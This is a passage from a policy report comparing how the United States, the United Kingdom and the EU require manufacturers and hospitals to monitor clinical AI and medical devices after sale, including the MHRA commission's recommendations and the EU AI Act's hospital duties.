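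Nearly all these rules specify who makes the decision. That protects patients from a fully automatic refusal, but a clinician who signs hundreds of refusals a day may add little protection. Regulators could learn more from an independent review of randomly chosen refusals. Medicare could start such reviews in the WISeR pilot, where it both hires the companies that use AI and checks their work.

### Who should monitor, and who should pay?

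When the FDA asked for comments in 2025, hospitals and manufacturers each had reasons why someone else should do more.

The American Hospital Association wants vendors to be responsible for the tools they sell. A hospital often can't see how a model works, and rural hospitals may have nobody to monitor it. If a manufacturer sends the same update to 500 hospitals, it makes little sense for all 500 to repeat the test. The association therefore wants vendor standards that specify performance measures, the thresholds that trigger further evaluation, and what vendors must tell users. It also suggests continuous surveillance for riskier devices and only periodic testing for others.

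This is persuasive for faults in the software itself, but many faults arise where the software is used. A manufacturer can't easily see that a hospital has changed its scanner or that nurses have stopped reading alerts, and it can't measure accuracy without the hospital's records.

The association weakens its own case by asking the FDA to keep decision support exempt from any monitoring standards. It argues that hospitals may build such tools for a few months to solve a particular problem, and that extra requirements would delay them. That argument is reasonable for a six-month project, but much less so for a commercial model that hundreds of hospitals have used for years. Under the exemption, neither the vendor nor the hospitals would have to monitor that model.

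Manufacturers argue that the rules they already follow are enough. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the trade association AdvaMed told the FDA not to build a new framework just for AI, and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed the clauses of ISO 13485 that already require feedback, complaint handling and improvement. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said manufacturers already study device logs and complaints. The best argument for their position is that these duties are legally binding and FDA inspectors can enforce them now, while a separate system for AI could take years to write and duplicate much of the work.

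Complaints are a poor way to find errors that nobody notices, such as a tumour missing from a report. There is also some evidence that the existing duties don't always work well. RAPS notes that complaint handling and feedback are among the most common problems inspectors have recorded under the new quality rule, along with risk management and purchasing. These findings cover all medical devices, so AI companies may do better or worse. The FDA could keep the quality system and specify what it expects for AI, for example that manufacturers must sample outputs and check them against later diagnoses. That would answer most of the objection to a parallel framework.

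Coleman and Pencina propose a cheaper compromise in their paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a health-policy think tank. It focuses on devices that may give different outputs for the same input and could seriously harm patients. Devices that adapt to new data would repeatedly undergo the tests from their original FDA review, at longer and longer intervals if they kept passing. Devices whose unpredictability is built into the model would be monitored for errors and safety events during use. Hospitals using the same device would share summary results in a registry, which would alert the manufacturer and the FDA to problems.

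This would spare small hospitals the considerable work of assembling test data. The proposal's weakness is how it selects devices. A fixed model is predictable, in that it always gives the same answer to the same input, but it can become dangerous when the patients or scanners change. An update to mammography machines, for example, tripled one AI's recall rate. Repeating an old test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test images would be the same. The registry might reveal it, if it included such devices. Participation would also be voluntary. Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to join because they fear lawsuits, but that fear may also discourage them from collecting evidence of their own products' faults.

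Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use, rather than regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes his argument and reports that three experts agreed. These centres have the patients' records, the specialists and the ability to fix a model within days. Requiring a full FDA application for each version might lead them to stop building or improving models.

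UC San Diego, itself an academic centre, instead recommends a single approach to oversight regardless of who develops the tool. A patient faces the same risk from a wrong prediction whether a company or a university wrote the software. A hospital that checks its own model also has a financial conflict of interest. Gottlieb's plan could work if lighter approval came with outside audits and public results. Without them, it would mostly formalise what the best centres already do and require nothing of the others.

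Bergman, a contributor to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, calls for a new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department to certify autonomous clinical AI. Developers' fees would fund it, as they fund part of the FDA's work. A 2025 report in JAMA instead proposes expanding the FDA's oversight and developing tools to measure effectiveness in clinical settings, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight*. The JAMA proposal at least addresses whether patients benefit, which hospitals and manufacturers hardly discussed in their comments.

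The most workable division seems to be for each party to check what only it can see. Manufacturers would test every release and compare results across hospitals, hospitals would watch for local faults and supply outcome data, and the FDA would set minimum standards and be able to demand the data. Hospitals would probably pay for much of this whoever had the legal duty, since vendors often pass regulatory fees on in their prices, as the hospital association complains. But all of a vendor's customers would share the cost, so a 50-bed hospital would pay a small part of the cost of a good monitoring programme rather than having to fund a worse one alone.

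## Which bodies are responsible in the United Kingdom and the European Union?

In Great Britain and the European Union, every device manufacturer must gather and review data on its products for as long as they are in use, whereas in the United States a manufacturer has to study a device after it goes on sale only if the FDA orders it to. EU law is also due to require hospitals to monitor riskier AI, but for medical devices this duty starts only in August 2028, and a proposed reform could cancel it before then.

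### What manufacturers in Britain must do now

Britain's current rules, in force since 16 June 2025, require manufacturers to actively track the safety and performance of products already in use, according to the MHRA's *First major overhaul of medical device regulation comes into force* (2025). Each device needs its own surveillance system, as the law firm Bevan Brittan explains in *Navigating the evolving UK medical device landscape*. Manufacturers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, but only ten if someone has died or unexpectedly suffered serious harm, and two if there is a serious threat to public health. They must also write safety reports every year for the riskiest devices and every two years for medium-risk ones.

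Under the UK and EU rules, a deterioration in a device's performance can be an incident, so drift counts as one if it could seriously harm someone. But like the American quality rules, they set no limit on how far an AI's sensitivity may fall. One manufacturer might compare a sample of the scans its AI cleared with later cancer diagnoses, while another might rely mostly on complaints and learn of missed tumours much later.

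Two law firms describe the rules' scope differently. Bevan Brittan says they apply to devices placed on the market or put into service from 16 June 2025. *New post-market medical device surveillance regulations take effect in Great Britain*, by CMS (the law firm, not the American Medicare agency), says they also cover devices already in circulation. Both could be right if "already in circulation" means models launched earlier and still on sale. A hospital that installed its software in 2023 and has only received updates since should ask the vendor in writing whether it treats that installation as covered.

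Devices sold in Northern Ireland remain under EU rules, according to Taylor Wessing's *Updated post market surveillance rules for medical devices in the UK*.

The larger weakness is how Britain classifies software. Makers of Class I devices, the lowest-risk group, declare for themselves that their products meet the rules, and no outside body checks before the products go on sale. Many AI products are in this class. HTN reports that the National Commission considers their risks and benefits poorly understood and thinks some need more than self-registration. Class I manufacturers still have surveillance duties, but no outside body reads their surveillance plans unless the MHRA asks for them.

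### The MHRA, the NHS and the inspectors

If a patient's lung cancer turns out to have been visible on a scan that AI software cleared a year earlier, at least five kinds of organisation might become involved.

The MHRA is the only one of these bodies with power over the manufacturer. It can demand information, order a company to recall a device or stop supplying it, and prosecute.

The hospital is responsible for using the software safely. In England, the national standard DCB0160 requires NHS organisations to manage the clinical risks of their health IT. A trained clinician has to oversee the work, and the organisation keeps a hazard log and a written safety case, which it should revisit when the software changes. The standard also applies to systems that aren't medical devices, so it covers the AI scribes that the MHRA leaves unregulated. But a hospital can have an up-to-date hazard log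 without ever having measured how many tumours its software misses.

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects health services in England. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own inspectorates. The CQC regulates the hospital rather than the product, and it does not test algorithms. It could ask who was responsible for the lung software and what they did about earlier warnings, and it can restrict or close an unsafe service.

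Professional regulators, such as the General Medical Council for doctors, deal with individuals, so they would ask whether the radiologist acted reasonably in relying on the software. Nobody has settled how much checking is reasonable when a hospital bought the software to save its doctors' time. Caroline Corby, who chairs the body that oversees these regulators, said in the MHRA's announcement of the Commission's report that professionals "need clarity about what is expected of them".

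The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients in England without assigning blame. It can recommend changes but can't impose them. According to its *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), HSSIB has begun investigating AI scribes in hospitals and considers their safety implications not fully understood. The investigation matters because manufacturers have no surveillance duty for scribes that only transcribe or summarise.

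Patients and staff can also alert the MHRA directly through the Yellow Card scheme. It began in the 1960s for doctors to report drug side effects, and now takes reports about devices from anyone. Like the American reporting systems, it depends on someone noticing the error and knowing that an AI was involved.

All of these bodies could investigate the missed tumour once somebody had found it, but none of them routinely counts how many tumours are missed.

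### What the call for evidence found

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on reform. The Commission ran a call for evidence from December to February and received 761 responses, about two-thirds from individuals and the rest from organisations. According to HTN, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is enough to ensure safety and performance, 61% thought its clinical evidence requirements were insufficient, and 65% wanted more done on post-market surveillance.

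These percentages describe only the people who answered. The MHRA's *Regulation of AI in healthcare* invited anyone with relevant views or experience to complete an open questionnaire, and people who are content with the rules have less reason to respond. We also can't infer from the 65% who should do the extra surveillance, because a hospital that wants vendors to do more and a vendor that wants hospitals to share more data would give the same answer.

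The responses to the Commission's call for evidence are most useful as a list of what worries people who deal with medical AI, but they are weak evidence of how many people share those worries. The *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* warns that some of the problems raised "might be better mitigated through governance, oversight or training" than through national regulation. The Commission also drew on polling designed to be representative and on the Health Foundation's workshops with the public.

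### What the Commission proposed

The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, in *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance did not change the law, so the proposals below are not yet legal duties.

Under staged authorisation, new AI models would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, like a learner driver with L-plates. They would get fuller authorisation once their safety and performance had been shown in practice. HTN adds that this might happen in partnership with healthcare providers that can show they are ready, with extra risk controls while the evidence accumulates.

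Utah's pilots show that details matter, such as how many cases each stage requires, what counts as passing, and what returns a system to full supervision. Choosing the hospitals is also difficult. If only well-prepared hospitals take part in the first stage, the results will show how the AI performs where staff watch it closely, but the next hospitals to get it may be much less prepared.

Staged authorisation could also test whether patients benefit, a use the Commission's summary doesn't mention. Only some hospitals have the AI during the first stage, so the MHRA could randomly choose which of the ready hospitals go first and compare their patients with those at the hospitals still waiting. This stepped rollout would add little cost. If the first stage measures only safety and performance, the chance to make this comparison will be gone once every hospital has the AI.

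The National Commission wants manufacturers to report on their devices' performance more regularly, and wants a defined process for telling the MHRA when performance is getting worse. At their March meeting, commissioners also agreed to consider building surveillance into predetermined change control plans (*Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission*, 2026). This is a good idea because American plans mostly test a new version before its release, and a plan that also required measurements afterwards could catch an update that worked on the test cases but failed in the clinic.

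In *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, Clive Flashman, of the charity Patient Safety Learning, lists a related recommendation to shift the balance of evidence towards the period after a product goes on sale. Like the FDA's similar idea, this would leave patients less protected if the later monitoring were limited.

A manufacturer's sales contract with a healthcare provider would set out which risk controls each of them must maintain. The health departments would also develop a "readiness toolbox" for hospitals to assess whether they can use an AI product safely. Hospitals would contribute their own methods and get access to other hospitals' methods in return.

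Contracts could settle many questions that hospitals now leave open, such as who tells whom about an update, who supplies the outcome data, and who can switch the software off at night. But a contract binds only the parties that sign it. If a hospital never asks for the performance figures its supplier promised, a patient has no easy way to make it ask, and the MHRA may never know. A small hospital negotiating alone would also probably get worse terms than a large one, which is a reason for the NHS to write a standard contract.

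Anyone would be able to look up what is known about an AI device's safety, including adverse incidents. The model is the MHRA's online profiles of suspected side effects for each drug. A bare count of incidents could mislead, because a device that reads a million scans a year in hospitals that report diligently will look worse than a rarely used device that nobody checks. Publishing the number of uses and the software version next to each count would make it much more informative.

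The Commission wants the MHRA to have wider enforcement powers, including fines for manufacturers that break the rules. The MHRA's strongest current measures are so drastic that it may hesitate to use them for a late report or a poor surveillance plan, and a fine would suit those cases better. Companies should be fined for hiding a decline in performance or failing to look for one, because fining them for the decline itself would give them a reason not to measure it.

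### What the government has promised so far

According to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the MHRA has committed to publishing draft guidance by the end of December 2026 on how manufacturers should manage changes to AI devices. It has also committed to begin consulting in 2027 on which software counts as a device and which class it belongs in. A full plan with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027.

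Staged authorisation is less certain, since the government has promised only to explore it. "Accepted in full" is accurate, but a reader could easily think it means the scheme will be introduced.

The most immediate step is the third phase of the AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for testing AI products with their developers and the health service. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) says this phase will focus on monitoring devices after sale and managing them safely throughout their lives. Applications opened on the day of the government's response. The results are meant to inform later guidance, so they will come too late for the December draft.

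The government has also said it will work on better routes to redress for patients whose care falls below the expected standard (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*). Surveillance affects redress because a patient seeking compensation has to find out what the software did and which version did it, and the hospital may no longer have that record. In the FAMOS test at two NHS trusts, the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days.

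### Can the NHS do the monitoring?

Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, welcomed the Commission's report but said in the MHRA's announcement that "the real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed. This is the most serious objection to the plan. The Commission knew about it, because providers' ability to monitor AI was one of four main topics in its *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes*.

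The funding announced so far doesn't resolve the objection. The AI Airlock will receive £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). Divided among England's roughly 200 NHS trusts, that would be about £6,000 each a year. The Airlock is a test programme and was never meant to pay for routine monitoring, so the money for that has to come from elsewhere. If trusts are given a new duty to monitor without the staff to do it, many will probably produce the documents without taking the measurements.

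Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, supported continuous monitoring in the same announcement, saying that a system's performance can change once it is in routine use. His company sells monitoring to the NHS, so it would gain from a duty to monitor, although the evidence on drift supports his claim.

However, the NHS has an advantage over American hospitals because each patient in England has a single NHS number and a national register records cancer diagnoses wherever they are made. If 30 trusts used the same lung software and each had ten patients a month with a cancer on their scan, pooling their data would supply the 69 cases from the earlier sample-size calculation in a week, compared with seven months for one trust. The register is some months behind, so the results would still be delayed. A small national team could pool and check the data for every trust at once, leaving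 the trusts to look for local faults.

None of this would help someone who consults a chatbot at home. The commissioners discussed how to oversee AI sold directly to the public, but the MHRA's power to act still depends largely on whether the company intends its product for a medical purpose.

### How EU device law works

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, and Britain's 2025 rules resemble its chapter on surveillance. Article 83 requires each manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout the device's life, and to use the results to update its assessment of benefits and risks. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are the same as in Britain. Under Article 88, a manufacturer must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could affect the balance of benefits and risks.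 This is close to a legal requirement to keep a control chart, but the manufacturer chooses the method, and the chart would count only the incidents that somebody noticed.

Two kinds of organisation check the manufacturers. Notified bodies are mostly private companies, such as Germany's TÜV SÜD, that national governments authorise to assess devices before sale. They audit the manufacturer at least once a year afterwards and can suspend or withdraw the certificate it needs to sell the device. Each country also has an authority that receives incident reports and can restrict a device or order it off the market. In France this is the medicines agency, ANSM. In Germany, a federal institute called BfArM assesses the incidents and the states do most of the enforcement.

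Manufacturers pay the notified bodies and can choose between them, which gives a notified body some reason to be lenient. Governments supervise them to counter this. For AI, the EU system still has one clear benefit over Britain's, because it puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, so an outside body reviews it. The same product may be able to enter the British market as a self-declared Class I device.

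EU law also has more detailed rules for models that hospitals build for themselves. Article 5(5) allows a hospital to make and use its own device without a notified body, but the hospital must explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, review its experience with the device in use, and correct any problems. British law largely leaves such models unregulated, as American law does.

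The Regulation requires manufacturers to provide evidence of clinical benefit, and for most AI devices they should keep collecting clinical data after sale. But its definition of clinical benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis, so a manufacturer of lung software can generally meet the requirement by showing that the software finds tumours accurately, without comparing patients who had the software with patients who didn't. The software in the invented eye clinics, which stayed accurate while the wait for treatment grew to eight months, could therefore pass a European review too.

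### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment, as most diagnostic software does. The Act calls the company a provider and the hospital a deployer.

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system's performance throughout its life and check that it still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The Act lets device manufacturers add these checks to their existing surveillance plans.

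Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, but for medical devices it covers only breaches of fundamental rights. If the lung software misses a tumour and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death only under device law. If the software misses far more tumours in women than in men, that may be discrimination, which the manufacturer would have to report under the AI Act. This requirement fills a gap, because a pattern across thousands of patients can be serious even if no single case looks like an incident.

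The biggest change is Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which requires hospitals to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. They must also monitor the system and pass relevant information to the provider. If a hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the national authority and suspend its use.

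The United States has no equivalent federal duty. Article 26 might prevent several of the failures described earlier, such as alarms that nobody was responsible for, but it has weaknesses. Hospitals must monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the manufacturer writes. If the instructions only tell staff to watch for error messages, the legal duty may require little more. Complying with the duty to suspend use can also put patients at risk, if it means switching off a system like the CONCERN early warning score.

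The Act also covers some systems that device law does not. Software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services is high-risk, as are systems for emergency triage and for setting health insurance premiums. A European public authority that used something like nH Predict to decide on home nursing would have monitoring duties under the Act. These duties, too, are mainly about whether the system works as required, and the monitoring wouldn't necessarily reveal that someone had raised the threshold to save money.

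### The delay, and a reform that could remove the duties

Most of these duties have not started. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2027 for medical devices and 2 August 2026 for the other uses just mentioned. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and 2 December 2027 for the other uses, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hospital in 2029 could therefore have duties under Article 26 for a newer product but none for its older lung software.

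A second reform could matter more. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to device law, one of which would move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's list of regulated products. The Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the Commission can write some of the Act's requirements into the rules for those products.

Manufacturers have a reasonable case for this. Under device law, they already have a surveillance system, a duty to report incidents and a notified body, and a second set of rules for the same product adds cost without obviously making patients safer. For Articles 72 and 73, the loss would be modest because device law imposes most of the same requirements.

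Article 26 duplicates little in device law, which contains almost nothing on how hospitals should monitor the devices they buy. The requirements that carry over for Section B products mainly concern a system's design, such as the quality of its data and whether a person can oversee it. Unless the final text adds a duty for hospitals, the move to Section B would remove the one part of the Act that has no counterpart in device law. The same proposal would give manufacturers 30 days instead of 15 to report many serious incidents, and let them update their safety reports less often. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree before any of this becomes law. To cut duplication, they could exempt manufacturers from the overlapping duties and keep the ones for hospitals.

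### The two systems compared

The table gives the position in December 2026, with the changes that are still to come.

| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who collects data? | Manufacturers. NHS bodies in England must manage risks but need not measure accuracy. | Manufacturers. Hospitals too from August 2028, unless the device reform removes the duty. |
| Who reviews it? | The MHRA, and an approved body (Britain's version of a notified body) for devices above the lowest class | Notified bodies and national authorities |
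| Who can stop use? | The hospital can stop using a device, and the MHRA can order it off the market. | The hospital and the national authority. A notified body can withdraw the certificate. |
| Must anyone check that patients benefit? | Mostly safety and performance. The Commission's staged authorisation would test the same two things. | Clinical benefit in law, but accurate diagnosis can count as benefit |
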